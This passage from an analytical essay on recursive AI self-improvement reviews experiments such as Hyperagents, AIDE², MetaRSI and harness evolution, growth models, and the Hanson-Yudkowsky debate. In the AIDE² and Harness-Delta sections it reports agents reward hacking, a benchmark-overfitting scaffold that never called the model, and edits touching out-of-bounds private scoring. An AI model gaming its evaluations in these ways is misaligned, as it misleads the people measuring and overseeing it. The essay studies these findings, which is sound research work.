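Some of the meta agents' changes were clearly about how to improve. One agent wrote a performance tracker that compared the average score of the last five versions with the average of the five before. Such a tool helps in deciding whether a line of changes is worth continuing, but not in judging a paper.

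#### Measuring the meta agent

Zhang and colleagues measure an improver directly with *improvement@k*. A meta agent gets k rounds to produce new task agents from a given starting agent. The system chooses the one that does best on a validation set, and improvement@k is that agent's test score minus the starting agent's. The meta agent can't edit itself during these rounds, so the measure reflects its ability at the start.

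They used this measure in the mathematics-grading experiment described in the previous section. At first they compared only complete hyperagents, old and new. Chen and colleagues didn't accept this as a same-start test, because the old meta agents came with their old task agents, which might have provided a better starting point.

The November 3, 2026 version of the paper, from just over two weeks after the census's cutoff, addresses that objection by transferring each part separately. With both starting from the original task agent, the transferred meta agent achieved a gain of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.66), while the interval for the original meta agent was 0.00 to 0.13. This is a same-start comparison under the census's rule, and the difference is large.

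Moved alone, the old task agents led to a median gain of 0.10, but the interval extends to 0.56, so they may have helped a lot in some runs.

The meta agent may have carried over lessons about grading as well as editing, because judging papers and grading proofs both involve comparing a text with a standard. The two sides of the comparison also ran for the same number of rounds but may not have used the same amount of compute.

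The advantage of starting with a hyperagent from an earlier run seems to be mostly speed, since a new one can apparently mostly catch up given enough rounds. In another experiment, the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds of mathematics grading. Hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

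Zhang and colleagues also tried a harder starting point, a mathematics grader that people had designed. After 200 rounds with a transferred meta agent, the grader's accuracy on the test set rose from 67% to 70%. They did not run the original meta agent for comparison, so the three-point gain is weak evidence about the improver.

The changes in Hyperagents reach rung 4, and the November comparison shows that they made the meta agent better at improving task agents. It is still unknown whether they also made it better at improving meta agents. The 200-round experiment comes closest to testing this, and it found no clear benefit.

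### AIDE² and the ignition test

Weco AI's AIDE² system accepted seven of 99 rewrites of a research agent and raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a training script, until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. A separate editor, which Weco's engineers built, then rewrites the agent. The editor ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the agent on Gemini 3 Flash.

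The research agent sees only public scores while it works. AIDE² grades it on private data and accepts a rewrite only if the private grade beats the best so far. A rewrite therefore can't be accepted by spending more or overfitting to the public scores.

The accepted rewrites changed how the agent searches. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one draft. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a new strategy on its best solution. It also reads a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history. On two of the test benchmarks, this shortened its prompts about fiftyfold, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

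The final agent included a rule that penalizes solutions whose scores look like flukes. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the agent's test runs, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

The rewrites also affected private scoring, which was supposed to be out of bounds. One task's private scoring script crashed if a single test case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents the crash. The patch is a legitimate repair, but it may account for some of the rise in the private grade. It can't explain the gains on the four outside benchmarks, although progress there was uneven, and the agent from step 47 beat the final one on two of them.

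The agents also became less prone to reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is meant to measure. In a separate set of programming tasks, each agent sped up small programs that run on graphics chips, and the researchers checked whether the speedup survived when a real training run used those programs. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, although the acceptance rule did not select for a lower rate. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

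Two more complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the run with seven was the most productive of the three.

#### What the ignition test compared

The human-built agent made every change, so none of these results concern the editor. The rewrites are on rung 2 of the ladder if the research agent counts as the learner. If the learner is instead the code the research agent works on, then the agent's search method is the learning procedure, and the rewrites are on rung 3.

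The ignition test compared a discovered agent with the human-built one as editors and was inconclusive, at 0.780 to 0.782. Srikanth and colleagues used the agent from step 47 both as the discovered editor and as the starting point for all six runs.

The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-built one needed about 40. This could mean that the discovered agent improves faster, but each agent had only three runs and the results were noisy, so the team drew no conclusion from this either.

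This tie doesn't show whether the rewrites improved editing, because the test didn't include the deliberately simplified research agent that AIDE² began with. If that agent would have edited poorly, then matching the human-built agent, which took two years to engineer, represents a large improvement, but if it would have edited just as well, the rewrites didn't improve editing.

Weco's comparison is the right one for deciding whether to replace the human-built editor. Comparing the step-47 agent with its simple ancestor would show whether the rewrites had produced a better improver. More runs of the existing test would settle only whether to replace the editor, and the team considered even those too expensive.

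### MetaRSI

Of the 2026 systems, MetaRSI has the clearest positive result from a same-start test. It works in *terms*, each a series of changes that ends when the system releases or rejects a successor. After each term, a higher-level agent reads the record and revises the instructions of the scheduler, which sets the order of changes to data, scaffold and weights.

For example, the record might show that the scheduler spent much of its budget training weights on too little data. The higher-level agent could then tell the scheduler to wait for more evidence, but it can't change which decisions the scheduler may make. No agent at any level can edit the final test or the rule for releasing a successor.

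Tan and colleagues had one fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, do all of these jobs, so no stronger model supplied the ideas. With equal budgets, scheduling the three kinds of change flexibly raised its average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points, compared with 6.6 for editing only the scaffold and 7.3 for following a fixed order chosen by people. This shows that a flexible schedule helps, but not that the scheduler itself got better.

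The evidence for that is the same-start test described earlier, in which the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Both started from copies of a system that had completed one term, so the 2.3-point difference came from the improver or from chance.

Tan and colleagues also compared complete five-term runs. The total gain was 26.2 points with the scheduler updates and 20.7 without them. The lead widened in every term, even though the gain per term shrank in both runs. As in any frozen-improver control, the 5.5-point gap reflects both the quality of the improver and the state of the system.

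This is a gain on rung 4, because the system revised how it chooses and proposes changes, and the revised version produced a better successor from the same start. But the test compared two improvers only one revision apart. To show that the improver keeps getting better, researchers would have to repeat the test with the improvers from terms three, four and five.

### Scaffold evolution against extra attempts

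All of these systems try many versions of an agent, and testing each version requires more attempts at the tasks. A simpler way to use the same computation is to give an unchanged agent more attempts.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared these options on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They started with a minimal scaffold and allowed each method five attempts per task. In one setting the methods could use the tasks' own tests to check their work, and in the other they had to rely on the model's judgment. The table shows average pass rates for three models:

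| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, keeping the best | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| One scaffold evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| A scaffold evolved separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Separate attempts performed best in both settings. Without tests, evolving a shared scaffold was slightly worse than doing nothing, and it lowered GPT-5.4's score by almost six points.

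The comparison with tests is a little unfair to the evolved scaffold because its 69.7% is the average success rate of a single attempt, while the 82.0% counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passed. When both are scored the second way, the evolved scaffold reaches 79.0% and trails by three points instead of twelve.

An evolved scaffold also has an advantage that the table doesn't show. Once evolved, it can be reused on new tasks without repeating the search, whereas taking the best of five attempts requires five attempts at every task. So the more important question is whether the scaffold helps on tasks it hasn't seen. Wang and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, chose among them using ten more, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average pass rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

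Results were much better on long games, where agents have to work out unfamiliar rules. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it kept refining its play with a fixed scaffold, and 77.5 when it could also revise its scaffold during each game, with the same limit of 2,000 actions. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote themselves tools, such as one that shows what changed between two frames of a game.

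Wang and colleagues suggest that these games leave more room for improvement, depend more on the scaffold, and give detailed feedback. On Terminal-Bench, a model with a single command-line tool can already solve most of the tasks it will ever solve. But the agents adapted to one game at a time, so their gains on games don't show that they found a scaffold that works well in general.

There is also a counterexample outside games in *TTHE* (2026), which evolves scaffolds for BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases. Running the unchanged scaffold ten times and taking a vote among the answers did worse than evolution with up to ten runs. However, evolution also used computation to propose and judge new scaffolds, so the two methods didn't use the same total computation.

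#### Where the gains come from

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the gain from an evolved scaffold into three parts by comparing four scores. Suppose the original scaffold scores 40 and the evolved one scores 70, a gain of 30 points. If the original scores 45 when given as much computation per task as the evolved one, then extra computation explains 5 points. If the evolved scaffold drops to 52 when the researchers disable every shortcut that works only on this benchmark, then overfitting explains 18. The remaining 7 points may be a real improvement.

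The researchers applied this analysis to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and method, 21 of which showed a significant gain. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computation explained 14%. Real improvement explained at most the remaining 32%, because the researchers can disable only the shortcuts they find.

Some of the shortcuts were blatant. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, one scaffold grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached a perfect score on the tasks used in the search. It never called the language model, and instead used a fixed list of where objects usually are and fixed steps for heating, cooling and cleaning them.

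The results for software engineering were more encouraging, with little overfitting in most cases. But two scaffolds whose gains could not be traced to overfitting or extra computation did worse than the original scaffolds on new tasks.

The improver was fixed in nearly all of these experiments, so the results concern rung 2. They don't contradict the same-start results for STOP, Hyperagents and MetaRSI, which compare two improvers. But they do raise the question of why a revised improver wins a same-start test. It could have learned to write scaffolds that use more computation or exploit the benchmark.

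MetaRSI limits computation and scores the final systems on tasks that the improvers never see. Hyperagents also uses separate test tasks, but its meta agent can add model calls to a task agent that starts with only one per answer, so some of the 0.62 gain in mathematics grading may come from extra calls. Zhang and colleagues could check this by giving the original grader the correct output format and as many calls per solution as the evolved graders use.

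## Whether a better improver means faster improvement

MetaRSI's updated improver beat the original when both started from the same point, yet the system gained less in each term than in the one before. This conflicts with a common claim about recursive self-improvement. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on the subject, an agent that only improves itself gets "a linear succession of improvements", while one that also improves its ability to improve gets exponentially more from each step.

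The same entry contains a counterexample to the first half of the claim. Like Yudkowsky, it classes human progress as non-recursive, though that progress was far from linear. A simpler example is a savings account, which grows exponentially under a fixed interest rule because each year's interest is a percentage of a larger balance. A fixed improver's progress can also be slower than linear if it fixes the easy errors first.

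### One improver and three kinds of problem

The second half fails because progress depends on the problem as well as on the improver. Suppose a system's gain in each round is the strength of its improver divided by the difficulty of improving at its current level:

gain = S / D(A)

Here A is the system's level, S is the improver's strength, and D(A) is the difficulty at level A. To keep things simple, let the improver be exactly as strong as the system, so S = A. The system starts at level 10, where the difficulty is 1, and therefore gains 10 points in the first round. This table shows the gains on three problems that get harder at different rates:

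| When the level doubles, difficulty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruples | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Doubles | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rises by 41% | 10 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 22.9 | 27.5 |

The improver gets stronger every round on all three problems, but progress slows on the first, stays steady on the second and accelerates on the third. By round 5 on the first problem, the improver has a strength of 32.4 and would gain 32.4 points on a copy of the original system, compared with 10 for the original improver. It would easily win a same-start test, but it gains only 3.1 points in its own run.

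None of the three cases is exponential. In this model, improvement is exponential only if the problem never gets harder, with gains of 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on.

An improver whose strength stayed at 10 would match the first row if it worked on the second problem, and the second row if the difficulty never changed. This is the diagonal problem again, since you can't tell from the gains alone whether the improver changed.

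Forethought discusses a standard equation that covers all these cases:

dA/dt = kAʳ

The left side is the speed at which the level rises, k is a constant, and r combines the help from a better improver with the hindrance from a harder problem. The three rows of the table correspond roughly to r = −1, r = 0 and r = ½. Growth is exponential when r is 1. When r is greater than 1, the level would reach infinity at a finite date, so some limit missing from the equation must slow growth before then.

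Yudkowsky has argued that recursive improvement "should either flatline or blow up", since anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. The economist Robin Hanson instead expected improvements to accumulate mostly gradually. In this equation, exponential growth needs an exact value of r. But for every r between 0 and 1, progress keeps getting faster without ever blowing up, so the range of outcomes between flatlining and blowing up is wider than Yudkowsky argued.

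### Three ways to measure speed

In the third row of the table, progress accelerates in points per round, but the percentage gain falls from 100% in round 1 to 36% in round 5. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) would describe this as growth that fizzles out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they count AI progress as *self-sustaining acceleration* only if its percentage growth rate rises while outside inputs, such as human labor and computing power, stay fixed. People can therefore agree about a system's gains and still disagree about whether those gains are accelerating.

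Calendar time is a third measure, and it depends on how long each round takes. Forethought shows that if every round takes the same time, such as six months, the level stays finite at every date, however quickly the gains grow. The level could become infinite at a finite date only if the rounds got shorter, with their length approaching zero.

Progress can also speed up in calendar time while each improvement takes more work, as *From Grind to Grasp* points out. Suppose a laboratory's researchers can do 10 hours of work a day in total, and its machines can do 1,000. One improvement takes 100 human hours and 2,000 machine hours. If both kinds of work can run at once, it takes ten days, because the researchers are the bottleneck. The next improvement takes 50 human hours and 4,000 machine hours, so it takes only five days, even though the machines do twice as much work.

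### Why improvement tends to get harder

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort was rising substantially across a range of industries, products and firms, while research productivity was falling sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so exponential growth in chip density has depended on a rapidly growing research effort.

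The same could happen in AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists rising research difficulty as a possible bottleneck, since researchers find the easy ideas first and may need larger experiments to find the rest. More capable AI could offset this by proposing better hypotheses that take fewer experiments to test. Improvement could still accelerate as research gets harder, but only if the improver's ability grows faster than the difficulty.

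Progress can also slow because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two stages of ten hours each, and AI can speed up only the second. Making that stage twice as fast saves five hours, and doubling its speed again saves only two and a half. The total can't fall below ten hours. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve becomes the main constraint. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

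### The recursive criticality model

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, offers a condition for when the feedback outweighs the rising difficulty. The model considers a small advance in AI's ability to do research, and has four main quantities:

- *Recursive gain*, a, is how much the advance would raise later research productivity if all of its benefit got through.
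- *Closure*, χ, is the share of that benefit that survives evaluation, training and deployment to reach the next system.
- *Frontier hardness*, σ, is how much less productive direct research becomes as capability advances.
- *Delay*, τ, is the time before the advance comes back as higher research productivity.

Small advances amplify themselves when

R = χa/σ > 1.

Suppose an advance could make research 6% more productive, but only half of that gain is realized, and the advance also makes further progress 2% harder. R is then 0.5 × 6 / 2 = 1.5. If one of two identical laboratories makes such an advance by luck, its lead over the other will grow. If the advance instead made further progress 4% harder, R would be 0.75 and the lead would shrink.

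The condition doesn't include the size of the research budget, because a bigger budget speeds up the feedback but also uses up easy ideas faster. A laboratory can therefore make rapid progress with R below 1, or slow progress with R above 1.

Delay doesn't affect whether R exceeds 1 either, but it limits how fast a lead can grow. The maximum growth rate is ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, a lead takes at least ten months to double, whatever the budget. With a delay of a year, it takes at least twenty.

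Runaway growth can also end by itself. As research approaches the limits of current methods, hardness rises and R falls below 1. A new method can raise those limits and start another period of amplification.

Burtsev simulated this for several values of recursive gain, with arbitrary capability thresholds for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence:

| Recursive gain | Highest R | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
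|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These dates aren't forecasts. Burtsev took the 24 years in the first row from expert surveys and chose most of the other numbers for illustration, because nobody has measured recursive gain, closure or hardness directly.

Feedback can matter a lot even when R stays below 1, and crossing that threshold doesn't cause a sudden jump. With a recursive gain of 0.5, R never comes close to 1, but feedback brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. With a gain of 3, R rises only slightly above 1 and drops back before AGI, yet the time from AGI to superintelligence falls to about 12 years. This pattern is more informative than the dates.

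Reaching the threshold also depends on who shares improvements with whom. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own advances, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's. Their combined R is 1.1, so advances amplify across the pair, though they would not within either laboratory alone.

### What evidence of compounding would look like

A single win in a same-start test is an improver gain, but compounding requires those gains to grow from round to round. Suppose the original improver adds 10 points to a test system, and the improvers from the next two rounds add 12 and 15 to identical copies. The improver gains are 2 and then 3, which is what compounding would look like. If the last improver had added 13, there would still be two gains, but they would shrink from 2 to 1.

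Progress can slow even while an improver's gains compound. For example, if the improver's strength doubles each round, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, while each point becomes four times as hard to gain, the system gains 10, 5, 2.5 and then 1.25 points.

A single same-start test can't show compounding, because comparing two gains takes at least three improvers. MetaRSI's revision added 2.3 points, so to show compounding, the next revision would have to add more than that from the same starting system. A clear win in the ignition test that Srikanth and colleagues ran on AIDE² wouldn't show that progress will accelerate either. On the first problem in the worked model, every new improver would pass such a test even though progress was slowing.

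Compounding is also harder to measure than an improver gain. If each improver's average result has a standard error of one point, the standard error is 1.4 points for an improver gain and 2.4 points for the difference between two successive gains. Measuring that difference as precisely as a single gain takes three times as many runs of each improver. Two increases in a row could still be luck, so a longer series would be more convincing.

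Genewein and colleagues want researchers to look for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that predict from early results when self-improvement will level off. Same-start tests wouldn't be enough for this. Researchers would also need to run one improver on systems from several rounds to see how quickly the problem is getting harder.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested a similar test for the claim that Moore's Law was already recursive because chip engineers used computers. He asked how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had sealed machines from 2018. This separates the effect of better tools from everything else that changed over those years.

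Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated this effect for AI research. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their calculation, self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold.

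That is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year of releases, and they believe the effect of each point has been growing. So the calculation is better evidence about the whole period than about its end.

### Whether acceleration belongs in the definition

Some researchers make acceleration part of the definition. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a truly recursive system as one that escapes diminishing returns and makes increasingly substantial improvements.

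The main reason to include acceleration is that it makes the subject important. An improver that gets slightly better each year and then stalls may never affect anyone outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues associate rapid acceleration with much larger effects. People would have less time to put safeguards in place, laws and institutions could fall behind, and a small technical lead could become a large difference in power.

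The main reason to leave acceleration out of the definition is that it depends on the problem as well as on the system. Yampolskiy himself notes that once a program plays checkers perfectly, no further improvement is possible. If an improver accelerated on Go but soon ran out of improvements on checkers, the same improver would count as recursive on Go but not on checkers under a definition based on acceleration.

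A defender could accept this, since a fire's spread also depends on its fuel. Burtsev similarly treats self-amplification as a property of the whole research system, including the problems it works on. But the label would then be of little use as an early warning, because in his model a system that has just crossed the threshold can look much like one making ordinary progress. People who waited for visible acceleration would recognize the change late.

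Yampolskiy's own classification is also hard to reconcile with a strict requirement. He sorts recursive systems by how many fundamental improvements they can make, starting with those that can make only one, and a single improvement can't show a trend.

Several recent accounts of recursive self-improvement don't require acceleration. Forethought includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out, Luo and colleagues set no growth rate in R1 or R2, and Anthropic defines the term by autonomy. Cunningham and colleagues find the term used so inconsistently that they study self-sustaining acceleration under its own name. Using separate names seems better, because a same-start test can show that the improver has gotten better long before anyone knows how hard the remaining problems are.

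## Whether human research and AI laboratories already meet the criterion

If recursive self-improvement doesn't have to accelerate, people may have been doing it for centuries. Writing let them keep methods as well as results, science gave them better ways to test those methods, and engineers use today's computers to design the next ones. Each of these lasting changes made further improvements easier. One could object that the criterion is too broad, since it would cover most of the history of technology and leave nothing special about AI.

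### Engelbart's three activities

Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, built a strategy around this kind of improvement. *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (Engelbart, 1992) divides an organization's work into three activities. For a company that makes water pumps, the A activity is making and selling them. The B activity improves A, for example by finding a faster way to assemble a pump. The C activity improves B, perhaps by trying each new assembly method on one production line before changing all ten.

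An investment in A raises output once, an investment in B raises its growth rate, and an investment in C makes the growth rate keep rising. Suppose the company's output normally grows by 2 points a year. Investing in A adds 5 points once, investing in B raises yearly growth to 3 points, and investing in C makes yearly growth, which starts at 2 points, rise by half a point each year. After two years, output has grown by 9 points with A, 6 with B and 4.5 with C. After ten years, the totals are 25, 30 and 42.5.

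The slow start may be one reason most organizations neglect C, which the Doug Engelbart Institute's *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement* describes as "barely a blip on the radar".

C reaches rung 3 of the four-rung ladder because it changes how the company learns to make pumps. It can reach rung 4 through what Engelbart called *bootstrapping*, in which B and C use their own products. All three activities involve spotting needs, designing solutions and learning from the results, so a better system for sharing test results would help the engineers who design pumps, the people who redesign the assembly line, and the people who plan the trials.

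The Doug Engelbart Institute says that all three activities already go on in any healthy organization. If so, a well-run pump company might count as recursively self-improving.

### Why Engelbart's tools didn't take off

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would use its tools to improve one another and keep the results to itself until it could dominate most industries. He thought Engelbart had come closest to trying this.

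Engelbart proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better tools, including better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should escape this problem.

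Yudkowsky argued in *Recursion, Magic* (2008) that "a computer mouse isn't recursive enough". Things might have gone differently, he wrote, if each click had raised the IQ of the mouse's inventor, Douglas Engelbart, by a point. In a later post, Yudkowsky supposed that Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter. An expected gain of 20% would then be a real gain of 2%, because a word processor doesn't help with thinking of good arguments.

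Yudkowsky used k for how much further improvement each improvement produces. If k is below 1, successive gains shrink toward zero. In one of his examples, k is 0.2. An optimizing compiler makes itself 20% faster, uses the extra speed to find another 4%, then another 0.8%, and its total gain never exceeds 25%.

He also argued that a small team gets most of its progress from outside. If it produces 1% of the progress it relies on, making itself 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

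This second argument depends on what counts as the system. Engelbart's tools fed back only weakly into his team's progress. But the whole computer industry adopted the mouse and hypertext, and nearly all of its progress in computing comes from inside the industry. If the industry is the system, the same tools could feed back much more. Yudkowsky doubted that even this effect was large. Some programmers still preferred Emacs, an old text editor, and he questioned whether computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

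### The brain that does the inventing

Yudkowsky's more general reply to the objection, which follows from his five levels, is that people have never rewritten the brain that does the inventing. He wanted people to accept that inventing agriculture differs from rewriting one's own source code before arguing about whether the two would have similar effects. He didn't claim that this difference proved AI would improve faster than people had.

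Hanson and Yudkowsky relied on very different evidence. Yudkowsky's came mostly from brains and programs. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people can build things that no chimpanzee can. He inferred that modest changes to a brain can matter enormously. He also noted that early AI systems showed no real intelligence when programmers gave them large stores of facts, which suggested to him that intelligence depends mostly on the underlying algorithms.

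Drawing on economic history, Hanson argued that many innovations let people change something they had previously had to accept, and that each of these opened up new ways to grow. He asked why only changes to "our mental architecture" should count as recursive. He also thought that being able to change one's own design need not bring the wisdom to change it well, and EURISKO's fate supports this.

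In his post on what he called Yudkowsky's "meta-level determinism", Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's view against the past. If deeper changes matter most, he reasoned, the largest increases in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He found little support for this ranking:

- Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two were of the second kind and none was of the first.
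- The arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised growth rates by a similar amount, though Yudkowsky's view seemed to predict a much larger effect from the first.
- Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.
- Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that networks of specialists were what mattered.

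Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. He wanted to measure how quickly better designs replace worse ones, which population and production figures may not reflect. For example, a new kind of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but needs 10% more energy may replace the old kind while the total number of wolves falls, because there are only so many rabbits.

Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed some other data to justify his confidence. That is a fair demand, but the historical record would be weak evidence even if they had agreed on how to read it. Farming changed the number of people, their diet and the problems they worked on, all at once. We can't tell from the growth that followed how much better the improver had become, just as we can't tell from a single run of a self-improving agent.

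Genewein and colleagues later proposed a classification that accommodates both views. *Genetic* improvement, named by analogy with human evolution, changes an AI's code and hardware designs. *Memetic* improvement comes from reusable products of thought, such as papers, proofs and software tools. *Cooperative* improvement comes from specialization, which frees resources for further specialization. For example, Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, even with all the physics books he wanted.

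Culture and cooperation account for most recent human progress because human genes change slowly. Genetic improvement could matter much more for AI, whose code can change quickly. Hanson's examples are mostly memetic and cooperative, while Yudkowsky's argument concerns genetic improvement. Genewein and colleagues' classification is broader than the criterion used here, because they count AlphaZero as memetic self-improvement even though its design stays fixed.

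### Where the system ends

Suppose two equally able teams of engineers start with the same unfinished program, one with the tools of 1950 and the other with today's. The second team would almost certainly make more progress. Whether this means the improver has gotten better since 1950 depends on whether the improver includes the engineers' tools or only their brains. Hanson and Yudkowsky could therefore agree on the result of this experiment and still disagree about whether it showed recursive self-improvement.

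The same choice comes up in AI:

| What counts as the system | In human research | In AI development | Has its improver gotten better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thinker alone | A brain | A model with fixed weights | No |
| The thinker with its tools | An engineer with a computer and notes | An agent with its scaffold | In some cases |
| The organization | A company or research community | A laboratory with its staff | Very probably |

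A model with fixed weights has the same abilities in every round, but an agent that can edit its scaffold may become a better improver, as the same-start comparisons on Hyperagents and MetaRSI suggest. A laboratory has many more ways to change its improver, since it can also hire people, reorganize teams, and train a new model to use in its next project.

The right boundary depends on the question. A forecast of the pace of AI progress should consider laboratories and the suppliers they depend on, while an assessment of what an AI could do without its makers should consider the agent and its scaffold. It is a mistake to switch boundaries partway through an argument, for example by crediting an agent with improvements that a laboratory's staff made.

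Progress made outside a laboratory complicates the last row of the table. If a laboratory's next model is better mainly because of published research and faster chips from a supplier, less of the improvement comes from the laboratory's own improver. Yudkowsky made this point about Engelbart's team, and it also applies to AI companies, though they probably produce far more than 1% of the progress they use.

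### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI companies and their researchers seem to disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started, but their statements could all be true, because only Anthropic's definition excludes AI that works with people. OpenAI sees "early signs" of it in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet". Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, think weak loops that include people are arguably already running. Their examples include automated searches for network designs and AI that helps design computer chips.

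Anthropic's essay is the most detailed of these accounts. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, thinks each version of Claude could eventually build the next without human involvement. People at Anthropic still choose the goals.

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code instead of its quality.

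Yudkowsky's typewriter argument also suggests caution. If writing code was never the hardest part of AI research, automating it will help less than one would expect from the amount of code. Anthropic replies that AI research advances mostly through small steps, in which people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude does this kind of work well. Even so, Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

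A different test is more informative about the improver. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

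This is close to a same-start test, with the training program as the learning procedure and successive Claude models as improvers. However, Anthropic doesn't give each model's budget, and a faster training program doesn't necessarily produce a better model. The starting program also left a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speedup in real training. But the later model did far better from the same starting point, and Anthropic made that model itself. If we treat the laboratory as the system, this is good evidence that one part of its improver has gotten better.

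Even if Claude wrote most of the code for Mythos Preview, that wouldn't be evidence that Claude improved itself, because staff could have made nearly all of the important decisions. To show self-improvement, Anthropic would need to find out how much worse Mythos Preview would have been if earlier versions of Claude hadn't helped build it.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could make some of those decisions. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time.

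The researchers had chosen badly in all these cases, so their choices were easy to improve on. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that Claude's judgment is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers.

### Why autonomy is a separate question

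A system can be autonomous without becoming a better improver, and vice versa. AlphaZero trains without human help, but its method of producing stronger players never changes. In the test with the training program, successive Claude models got much better at speeding it up, but people chose the task, wrote the checks and trained each new model.

Another Anthropic experiment shows a high degree of autonomy but gives no evidence that the improver itself got better. Teams of Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

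People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. They also had much more working time than two people have in a week, and their result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The study shows that agents can do a lot of research by themselves, but not that doing it made them better at research.

Removing people can speed up progress even if the improver stays the same, so the two questions are easy to confuse. Suppose an AI works for three days each round, then waits two days for a person to review the result. Without the review, the AI can complete ten rounds in 30 days instead of six. It is no better at finding improvements, and it may keep more bad changes because nobody is checking them.

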